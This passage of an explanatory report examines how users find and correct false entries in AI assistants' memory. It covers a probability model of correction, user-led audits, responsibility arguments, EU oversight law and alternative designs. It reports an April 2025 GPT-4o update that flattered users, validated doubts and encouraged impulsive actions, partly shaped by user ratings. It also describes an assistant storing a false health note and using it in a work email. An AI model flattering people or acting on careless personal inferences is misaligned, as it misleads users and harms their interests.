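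Another participant in the same study suggested asking about two things, one the assistant should remember and one it shouldn't. If it recalls only the first, the user at least knows that its memory was working during the test. She can also repeat the task that caused the trouble, such as asking for a message about a site visit, and see whether driving comes up. This tests the assistant's behavior, which she cares about most, but one draft that leaves out driving doesn't prove that the next one will too.

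People with access to the system's internals can check more, but they still have to decide what counts as removal. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, modified Google's open Gemma 3 models to track which stored activations came from each exchange in a conversation. When the user deleted an exchange, the system stopped using the activations from it. The best-performing version passed the tests on six of eight records and revealed fewer deleted answers than a model that was only told to forget.

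However, Ramesh could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange. The model had read the deleted text before computing the later activations, so they might carry traces of it. Detecting such a difference is easier than recovering the fact, so the deletion may be good enough for most purposes. But the user of an ordinary assistant can't run even the easier test.

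Xu and colleagues want evidence of deletion to come from the system's own records instead of the model's answers. A user in the EU can get something close to this by requesting a copy of her data before the deletion and another after the 30 days. This is slower than asking the chatbot, and it depends on the company including everything it holds about her. She would also have to read the second copy closely, because a search for "epilepsy" would miss a note that she prefers not to drive.

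## How much one user catches, and how much many users catch together

The woman in the example has to succeed at every step, from seeing the false note "User has epilepsy" to checking that it is gone, to remove it permanently. No published study appears to have followed users through every step, so nobody knows how often they succeed. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives a rough estimate and shows which improvements would help most.

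### The odds for one wrong entry

For a single wrong entry in an assistant's memory, the calculation is:

chance of a lasting correction = v × l × n × j × f

Here v is the chance that the memory page shows the entry, and l is the chance that the woman looks at the page if it does. If she looks, n is the chance that she notices the entry. If she notices it, j is the chance that she judges it to be wrong, and f is the chance that she then fixes it for good, which includes checking. Each chance assumes that the previous step succeeded, so the formula works even if the steps affect one another. With plausible numbers, the result is low:

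0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.035, or 3.5%

Only the first number is close to a measurement, since ChatGPT's page listed 49% of what Jarin and colleagues found it had stored. The others are assumptions. The 25% for looking may be generous, because only 36% of the Google users in Farke and colleagues' first study had ever visited My Activity. The 50% for noticing is between the catch rates for permission prompts (13.6% and about 60%), although those also depended on people's judgment. The 70% is there because she can't easily call some entries, like "fears failure", true or false. The 80% is based on the assumption that she usually remembers to delete the original chat as well as the note.

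The table shows how the 3.5% would change if one step improved and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Assumed chance | Result if this chance rose by 10 points | Result if this step always succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page shows the entry | 50% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| She looks at the page | 25% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| She notices the entry | 50% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| She judges it to be wrong | 70% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
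| She fixes it for good | 80% | 3.9% | 4.4% |

Getting the user to look at the page helps most because that step has the lowest chance of success. A perfect delete button would barely raise the chance of a lasting correction, since few users would reach it. If she always looked at the page and always noticed the entry, that chance would rise to 28%. It could not exceed 50% whatever she did on the page, because the page leaves out half of the entries. For Copilot, whose page listed none of the stored facts in that audit, the chance is zero however careful she is.

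These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the five chances were 40%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 50%, the result would be about 0.4%. If they were 80%, 50%, 80%, 90% and 90%, it would be about 26%. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing improvements than for predicting how many mistakes people will correct.

The odds are also much better once a mistake causes visible trouble. If the woman sees a draft email saying that her condition makes driving difficult, she has a reason to check her memory page and knows what to look for. With a 90% chance of looking and a 90% chance of noticing, the overall chance rises to about 23%. But this depends on the mistake showing up somewhere she can see it before it does harm.

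### Four minutes a month

Reading the page takes little time. In the records that Dash and colleagues studied, people with any saved notes had about 32, usually a sentence each. Suppose the notes average 12 words, and the woman reads 250 words a minute, the speed McDonald and Cranor used for privacy policies, then spends five seconds deciding whether each note is right. She would need about a minute and a half to read the list and nearly three minutes to judge it, a little over four minutes in total. Checking monthly would take about 50 minutes a year, compared with 244 hours for reading the privacy policy of every website she visited.

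People may neglect the page mainly because they get little from checking it, since the time it takes doesn't explain the neglect on its own. About three of the 32 notes would have weak support or none, and many of the others would be trivial. One note in the study recorded that a user had described their hair "as looking like a basket of bananas". If the three doubtful notes were all wrong, she would permanently correct fewer than one on average during her first visit, under the assumptions above. The next month, she would mostly be rereading notes she had already checked.

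Regular visits would still give her more chances to notice a mistake. If each visit gave her an independent 50% chance of noticing a listed entry, she would notice it within three visits 87.5% of the time. Her overall chance of a lasting correction would then be about 25%, after allowing for entries the page leaves out. These estimates are optimistic, because someone who has skimmed past a note once will probably do so again.

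The four minutes also don't include fixing anything. Deleting the chat a note came from and testing the assistant a month later could easily take longer than reading the whole list.

### How rare reports add up

Many people may have the same problem. Suppose an update makes an assistant record relatives' illnesses as the user's own, and 50,000 people get such a note. Most of them never look at it, and only one in 10,000 reports it to the company. If q is the chance that any one person reports the fault, N is the number of people affected, and they act independently, then:

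chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Each person has a 99.99% chance of staying silent. The chance that all 50,000 stay silent is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%, so the company has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one report. As a rule of thumb, the chance reaches 95% at about 3/q affected users, where q is each person's chance of reporting. Here that is about 30,000 people. But if only one person in 100,000 would report the fault, the chance of a report from 50,000 users is 39%.

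One report may not be enough to prompt an investigation. With these numbers, the company would receive five reports on average. If it investigated only after receiving ten, the chance of an investigation would be about 3%. With 200,000 affected users, the chance would be over 99%.

Actual feedback rates suggest that one in 10,000 is a cautious figure for faults people can see. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that users of a public chatbot marked 0.1% of its replies as inappropriate. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 0.6% of its replies over nine weeks. But people rate replies while reading them, and they would probably report far fewer mistakes on a memory page they rarely open.

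Individual users left most poor replies unreported in the chatbot study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of replies. Paid raters judged a sample of the replies that had received no feedback and rated 17.5% of them less than good. Even if every thumbs-down was deserved, users had marked only about one poor reply in nine. A company can still learn about a common fault from so few reports, because only some of the affected users need to report it.

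### Faults that experts missed

Groups of users have found faults that companies' own checks missed. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that had spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. After release, the team learned that the software labeled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Users of different faiths would spot this immediately, but the team had not thought to check for it.

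Shen and colleagues call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when people detect and investigate such problems during normal use. They collected 15 cases and studied four in depth. The best known began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague. Twitter automatically cropped the preview to show only the user, who had lighter skin, and did the same when he flipped the picture.

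Thousands of others joined in, and some designed careful tests. One person put Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that the software might be responding to McConnell's red tie, a user swapped the ties and McConnell still appeared. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. After the public tests, it announced that it would rely less on machine learning for cropping and give users more control.

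Somebody had complained about the same software in January 2019, when it cropped the heads of two women out of a news photo but kept those of two men. Few people joined that discussion, and it led to no change. The formula above measures only whether somebody notices and speaks up, which happened in both cases. The cases differed in how many others joined in and tested the claim. Shen and colleagues suggest several reasons for this, including greater public attention to racial justice in 2020, but leave the question open. They found their 15 cases through their own knowledge and searches of news and social media, so they probably missed many complaints that went nowhere.

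Other researchers have tried to make this kind of auditing less dependent on luck. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool for checking Perspective API, which websites use to detect toxic comments. A person rates about 20 comments, and the tool uses these ratings to predict how that person would rate a much larger collection. It then shows where Perspective's ratings differ from these predictions. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

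Seventeen people without technical training tried IndieLabel. They found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that the communities they targeted have reclaimed. Participants sometimes disagreed with one another, for example over whether a slur for people with intellectual disabilities was always unacceptable. Developers can't treat every disagreement with the software as an error, but they can learn from these disagreements where a single standard will fail some users.

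Later tools apply the idea to generative AI. Deng and colleagues (2025) built WeAudit, which lets people examine image generators, discuss what they find and check one another's reports. They tested it in a three-week study and interviewed people who develop generative AI products. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* that WeAudit's users found subtle failures that others had missed, and that the developers considered the reports useful.

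Park and colleagues gave 71 people AI helpers for testing a shopping chatbot. The helpers suggested things to try, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The average share of attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. However, participants often accepted the AI's assessments and drafts with little change. If users stop judging what they report, a company gets more reports, but those reports lack the personal knowledge that is the reason for asking users.

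The participants in all these trials had agreed to look for faults, so the results show what users can find when they try. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a recent example from ordinary use, in which three changes in March and April 2026 made Claude Code, a programming agent, worse. One change was meant to discard Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug caused the software to keep discarding it on every turn for the rest of the session.

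The bug passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Users couldn't see that the reasoning was missing, but they noticed that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples helped it find and fix the faults. Its engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause of the symptoms.

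Another of the three changes lowered the amount of reasoning Claude did by default. Anthropic told users about it and added notices explaining how to change the setting. Most users kept the new default, but enough complained that Anthropic reversed the decision for everyone after about a month.

### Mistakes about one person

Having more users doesn't help catch a mistake that concerns only one of them. If ChatGPT stores a note that confuses one woman with her mother, N is 1 and the chance of a report is q. The other users can't see the note and wouldn't know it was wrong if they could.

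In an example from Dash and colleagues, a user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting. ChatGPT then saved a note that the person's occupation had changed to creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether that note is a mistake, because the request sounds as if it was about a fictional character, but only the user would know.

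Separate mistakes may still share a cause, as in the example of the faulty update. Each person would see one wrong note and might think it was a one-off, so someone would have to bring the complaints together to recognize the pattern. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that could help, because it collects real conversations along with users' own accounts of what they wanted and whether they got it. Fixing the update would prevent new mistakes but might leave the existing notes in place, and each user would still have to find her own.

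### Faults that appear only in comparison

If a system hides a fault from everyone, q is zero, and adding users makes no difference. But some hidden faults become visible when people compare what they see. In September 2025, volunteers did this with Instacart, an American grocery service that offered stores AI software for testing prices. The company wrote of these tests on its website, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

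For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 people added the same items from the same store to their carts at the same time and sent in screenshots. About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one store in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Each person saw a single, ordinary price, so even a very attentive shopper would have had nothing to report.

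The comparison took considerable organization. Researchers guided most volunteers through the shopping on hour-long video calls, yet could use only 193 of the 437 submissions. Many of the others had missing screenshots, the wrong product or the wrong store. The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices and shoppers' age, income, gender or race, and random price tests are a good explanation for the differences. The volunteers were not typical shoppers, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone.

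Instacart ended the tests on 22 December, soon after the study came out. According to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), the company said it had assigned prices at random and had not used personal information. The previous week, it had agreed to pay $60 million to settle a separate federal case about its advertising and fees, so the study may not have been the only pressure on the company.

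Memory pages are harder to compare than prices, because two people's pages should differ. Volunteers could instead use invented personas, as Jarin and colleagues did, or change a displayed attribute and ask again, as TalkTuner's participants did. Both methods can expose a fault in how the system treats people in general, though they wouldn't reveal a mistake about a real person.

### When users share a mistaken view

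The formula assumes that people act independently, but users often share beliefs about how a product works. If everyone thinks that deleting a chat also deletes the memories saved from it, nobody will report that the memories are still there. Let c be the chance that users share a misunderstanding that keeps all of them silent. The formula then becomes:

chance of at least one report = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

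If c is 30%, the chance of a report can never exceed 70%, no matter how many people use the product.

Shared beliefs can also produce many reports of a fault that may not exist. Shen and colleagues describe small businesses that suspected the review site Yelp of hiding their positive reviews because they had refused to buy advertising. They exchanged theories and evidence on Yelp's forums, and the dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits. None succeeded, and nobody proved the bias. Once a theory is popular, people may read every missing review as proof, so 700 complaints can provide much less evidence than 700 independent observations.

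People can also like a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the small group of users who tried the updated model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

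Users' ratings probably also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its training signals, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company also found that a user's saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse. It monitored user feedback and other signals, and began withdrawing the update four days after starting the release. A few experts had noticed a problem that the pooled ratings hid, and more ratings of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

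### Reports that lead nowhere

A report helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 people who use language models, found that 152 had sent written feedback. Only 17 answered the question about how satisfied they were with the follow-up, which suggests that most heard nothing back. A company can use feedback without replying to it, but people who get no answer may see little reason to write again.

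A company that reads user feedback may still not recognize a fault that users are reporting. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic did not open the investigation that found the bugs until late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The company had the same difficulty with the Claude Code complaints in March 2026. The three changes behind those complaints affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

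A company can also lose its users' trust during the delay. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Anthropic had declined to answer, on the record, its specific questions about the complaints. The head of Claude Code had publicly explained the lower reasoning setting, but Anthropic did not publish its full account of the three faults until 23 April. By then, according to Fortune (2026), some users had canceled their subscriptions and complained of feeling "gaslit".

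Good evidence doesn't guarantee attention either. Booking.com guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site gave it an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. They couldn't discuss this with each other on the site, so they complained separately in their hotel reviews. A researcher later confirmed the problem with a formal test. Shen and colleagues note that it received little publicity, unlike the unproven claims about Yelp, although Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

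An engineer can investigate a complaint much more easily with an example that reproduces the problem. The AI developers whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted such examples, partly to check whether a fix had worked. Users can easily provide one when the fault is in a hotel score or a cropped photo. But to show how an assistant came to save "User has epilepsy", the woman might have to send the company the conversation about her mother's hospital appointment.

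## Who should carry the duty, and designs that ask less of users

A company that gives users a memory page can argue that they are responsible for any mistakes that stay on it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The notes are about the user, so she has the most at stake.
2. She knows better than anyone whether they are true.
3. She can open the page and change them.
4. She is therefore responsible for keeping them accurate.

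### Does the duty follow?

Most notes an assistant keeps are about the user, but some describe other people. Taheri and colleagues interviewed a user who does research for clients. The assistant began to treat a client's details as the user's own, and even recorded employers the user had never worked for. The user could correct those entries, but the client, who also had an interest in what the assistant kept, could not see them.

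The woman in the example knows the facts of her life best, but this doesn't help her much with disputable entries such as "fears failure" or with predicting how the assistant will use a note.

She also has less power over the notes than the argument assumes. Memory pages can leave out much of what an assistant has stored, and most people in the trial by Xu and colleagues didn't find their memory page without help. It is unfair to hold people to a duty they can't carry out with reasonable effort. A company could remove much of this objection by building a complete page that is easy to find.

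Even if the page were perfect, the woman would not be to blame for an entry she never checked. She knows whether the entry is true, which gives her a strong claim to the last word on it. But patients also know better than doctors where it hurts, and a doctor who doesn't ask is still responsible for the diagnosis. The company wrote the software that misread her remark, and it decided to save notes without asking her.

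The company can also prevent many mistakes with less total work than users can. Checking 32 notes every month takes a user about 50 minutes a year. For a million users, that adds up to about 830,000 hours, roughly what 400 full-time employees work in a year. A fix that stopped the assistant from recording relatives' illnesses as the user's own would take about the same work however many people used it. No fix would catch everything, so the company would still need users to report some mistakes, but that is a reason to make reporting easy rather than to make users responsible.

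### Consent, control and blame

The legal scholar Daniel Solove made the best-known case against relying on individuals to manage their own data in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), where he argues that people's consent is often not meaningful. In a summary of the article, Solove gives several reasons. Too many organizations hold data about each person for anyone to deal with them all separately. Harm often comes from combining pieces of data that each seemed harmless when the person shared them. People also can't weigh the risks of sharing something without knowing how others will use it later. Yet once they agree, the law treats their consent as permission for almost any use.

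Even careful people fail to manage their privacy well. Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox* describes Solove's later argument that this can be perfectly rational, because the task is never-ending and "does not scale".

This criticism applies only partly to an assistant's memory. One company holds the memory, and a user can read the list in a few minutes, so the number of organizations is a smaller problem than with cookie banners. But the uncertainty about later use is at least as serious, as the woman's message to her new manager shows.

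The rules for using notes can also change after a user has checked them. In August 2026, Anthropic began sharing Claude's memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, its product for longer tasks. Someone who was happy for Claude to use the notes in conversation might have judged them differently if she had known they would also inform an agent's actions.

Solove later proposed giving consent less weight. Schneier (2024), in *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation*, quotes a summary in which Solove calls most privacy consent "fictitious" and argues that organizations relying on it should owe people certain duties. For assistants, this would mean that a user who leaves memory on permits the company to save notes but doesn't excuse it for saving them carelessly.

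A user who is expected to check an AI system's notes may also be blamed when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens to people who work with automated systems. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over the system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

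One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but points out that the control room had misled them and that managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes.

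Elish makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Automation normally did most of the flying, which left pilots with little practice for when it handed control back to them.

Users of a memory page that lists half of the stored facts are in a position somewhat like that of the Three Mile Island operators, though with far lower stakes and no training. If the woman's manager learned about the supposed epilepsy, the company could point out that she could have deleted the note and that she sent the email herself. Both would be true, but neither would explain why the assistant saved a false note or used it in a message about a site visit. Elish studied operators and drivers, so this is a prediction about assistants, not a finding of the article.

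### The case for keeping the user's say

Taking decisions away from users has a drawback too. If the woman doesn't decide what the assistant remembers, the company will, and it may want a detailed memory for its own reasons, such as making customers less likely to leave. Solove calls this problem the consent dilemma. People's consent is often not meaningful, but rules that protect them by restricting their choices deny them even more freedom.

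People want different things. One participant in the trial by Xu and colleagues compared AI to "a stranger, except it knows everything" and was less concerned about it knowing their race or religion, which a stranger might easily know. Another wanted an assistant to get to know them a little. A third treated some emotional conversations like diary entries, which they were willing to share at the time but did not want the assistant to bring up later.

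A protective rule can burden the people it is meant to help. A blind participant interviewed by Taheri and colleagues said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see." If a company refused to store any health information, that person would have to repeat the reminder in every chat.

These are good reasons to let users decide, but they don't show that users must do the checking. A company could be responsible for choosing cautious settings, testing its software and fixing faults, while the user could overrule its decisions about her own notes. If she ignored the page, she would lose only the chance to change it.

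Most people keep the settings they start with, as the cookie experiments showed, so under this arrangement the company that chooses the default largely decides what assistants remember about millions of people. That choice needs outside scrutiny, which individual users can't provide.

### When a user's interests point the wrong way

Users sometimes have reasons to leave a mistake alone. Suppose an assistant wrongly concludes that a man is a nurse and starts leaving basic warnings out of its answers about medicines. He may enjoy being treated as an expert or prefer the shorter answers. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, about a third of the inferences that participants rated as inaccurate did not make them uncomfortable, though the results don't show how many of those were flattering.

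A false entry can even get someone better service. Some participants in the TalkTuner study received more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A woman who kept that setting would be acting sensibly, but her record would be wrong, and the company would be less likely to learn that its chatbot treated women worse.

Mistakes can also harm people who never use the assistant. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 13 Deployer*, says that an AI system may affect people other than the person or organization using it. A landlord's assistant might wrongly note that a tenant pays late and mention this in a reference. The tenant could be turned down for a new home, while the landlord would have little reason to check the note. Making users responsible for correcting mistakes works best when the mistakes harm the users themselves.

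### Where European law puts oversight

The AI Act makes organizations responsible for oversight. It distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and deployers, which use them. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the risks, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behavior, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

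The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. An ordinary user has authority over her own notes but usually lacks the training and support. The law doesn't require her to act as an overseer. The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity.

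None of this gives the woman much protection. An assistant that helps with emails would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to its memory. If her employer used an assistant to rank job applicants, that use probably would be high-risk, and the employer would have to assign someone to oversee it. Users of everyday assistants depend mainly on data protection law, which gives them rights to see and erase their data.

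The high-risk rules do not apply yet either. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

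Even trained overseers may not be able to do what the law expects. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that the policies depend on people doing this effectively, but research suggests that they can't. The policies can therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and software companies avoid responsibility for the harm their systems cause.

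Article 14 has a similar weakness. It requires overseers to be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but people can know about a bias and still have it. Working conditions also matter. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*. Anthropic's test with planted commands showed that technical skill alone is not enough either.

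Green proposes a shift from human to institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that any human oversight it relied on would work. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead. A similar test would suit assistants. A company that relied on users to correct its notes would first have to plant mistakes in test accounts and show how many of the mistakes ordinary people found and fixed.

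### Designs that leave less to the user

Companies can also reduce how much checking anyone has to do. The table compares six designs by what each leaves the user to do and how each would handle the false note "User has epilepsy".

| Design | What the user still has to do | What would happen to the note |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding sensitive topics by default | Turn on the topics she wants remembered | The assistant would not save it, if the software recognized the topic |
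| Expiry dates | Renew the notes she wants to keep | It would be gone before the email only if it lasted less than two months |
| Separate contexts | Keep each chat in the right place | It would probably still reach the email, because both chats were about work |
| Alerts for unusual entries | Judge the few notes that the software flags | She might see it and recognize the mistake |
| Software that reviews on her behalf | State her preferences and settle unclear cases | The software might keep it out of the email but could not tell that it was false |
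| Independent audits | No routine work, though only she can correct some facts | Auditors might find the cause but would not find her note |

Excluding sensitive topics by default has the most supporting evidence. Xu and colleagues drew FENCE's categories from 179 real cases, and four of the 15 people who tried the system kept every category protected. Anthropic introduced a narrower version for Claude in August 2026, covering topics such as health, religion, politics and gender identity. Its public description does not mention several of the study's categories, including emotional vulnerability, traumatic events and sensitive career information. An example of the last is that someone might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for another job.

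FENCE's categories are hard to apply consistently. The best of four language models found 98% of the labels that all three human judges had agreed on, but only 89% of those that two of the three had chosen. The judges disagreed about whether a serious workplace injury counted as a traumatic event. What users want remembered also depends on context. One participant pointed out that a novelist might want the assistant to remember a fictional character's traumatic past.

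Xu and colleagues argue that it is safer to exclude too much than too little, because a user can add missing information later but can't easily undo an unwanted memory. This is generally true, but FENCE also deletes protected chats, so a user who notices the exclusion too late would have to type everything again. An assistant could also relearn an excluded fact from a connected calendar or email account, so the researchers want the same rules to apply to information from every source.

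Expiry dates would help most with facts that go out of date, such as an address or a job search. FENCE lets users keep a protected chat for one day, three days or a week, and one person Taheri and colleagues interviewed suggested that companies keep data for no more than a year. Neither study tested expiry on its own, so there is little evidence about which period would work best. A short limit would also delete facts that stay true, such as a food allergy or the use of a wheelchair. And if an assistant keeps rewriting its profile of a user, each revision might restart the expiry period unless the company counts from the user's original message.

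Some people already separate contexts themselves. One participant in the same interviews has different accounts for business, personal life and hobbies. The participant also uses Google's Gemini with one persona for nutrition and another for mental health, but information from these personas shows up in other conversations. When asked where to go for dinner with a friend, Gemini responded that the suggestion didn't fit the participant's diet. Separate accounts should be more reliable, but they take more work, and users have to enter facts that matter everywhere in each one. Even perfect separation probably wouldn't have helped in the woman's case, because she mentioned the appointment while writing one work email and the note reappeared in another.

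Alerts for unusual entries would take little of people's attention. In FENCE, a banner above the message box names any sensitive category the software detects, and five of the 15 participants said this gave them a clear idea of what they had just disclosed. But participants used FENCE for less than an hour, so they had little time to get used to the banners.

False alarms would be a problem even for fairly good software. Suppose three of a user's 32 notes are wrong, and the software flags 80% of wrong notes and 10% of correct ones. On average, it would flag 2.4 wrong notes and 2.9 correct ones, so more than half of the alerts would be false alarms. If it flagged only 3% of correct notes, about a quarter of the alerts would still be false. The software would also miss many mistakes that look ordinary, such as a note that the user lives in Leeds when she moved away years ago.

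Software could make some decisions for users. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether an imagined personal assistant should share various kinds of data with the tools it used, for example to book a flight. The researchers then built a system that predicted each person's answers from their earlier ones and those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. With no earlier answers from that person, accuracy fell to 66.9%. Accuracy reached 94.4% when the system decided only the cases it was most confident about and left the rest undecided.

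These figures measure how well the system matched people's choices, which may not have been good. Wu and colleagues found that participants often allowed too much or too little sharing, so a perfect predictor would repeat their mistakes. Software can do better when it checks for a specific danger, as Anthropic's automatic reviewer did with the planted commands. For the woman's email, it could check whether a message to a manager needed to mention her health, without knowing whether the note was true. But a mistake in the reviewer could affect every user at once, and the company that wrote the notes would probably also supply the reviewer.

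Independent auditors could examine what users can't see. An auditor with access to the company's servers, which Jarin and colleagues lacked, could compare the memory page with the full record and check whether deleted data was gone. If auditors used invented personas, as Jarin and colleagues did, they wouldn't have to read real users' notes. Feng and colleagues propose that organizations already testing AI systems before release, such as government AI safety institutes, could verify that required controls work as expected.

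Auditors would also need to know what the company had promised. Xu and colleagues suggest that companies publish definitions and borderline examples for each protected category, report how reliably their software recognizes it, and keep a dated copy of each version of the rules. An auditor could then tell whether the software had broken the company's rules or the rules had changed.

Audits also have limits. A company could change its product soon after an audit, and an auditor that depends on the company for payment or access might hesitate to criticize it. Audits can also easily miss rare faults. An audit using 100 invented accounts would have only about a 10% chance of encountering a fault that affected one account in a thousand. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 accounts.
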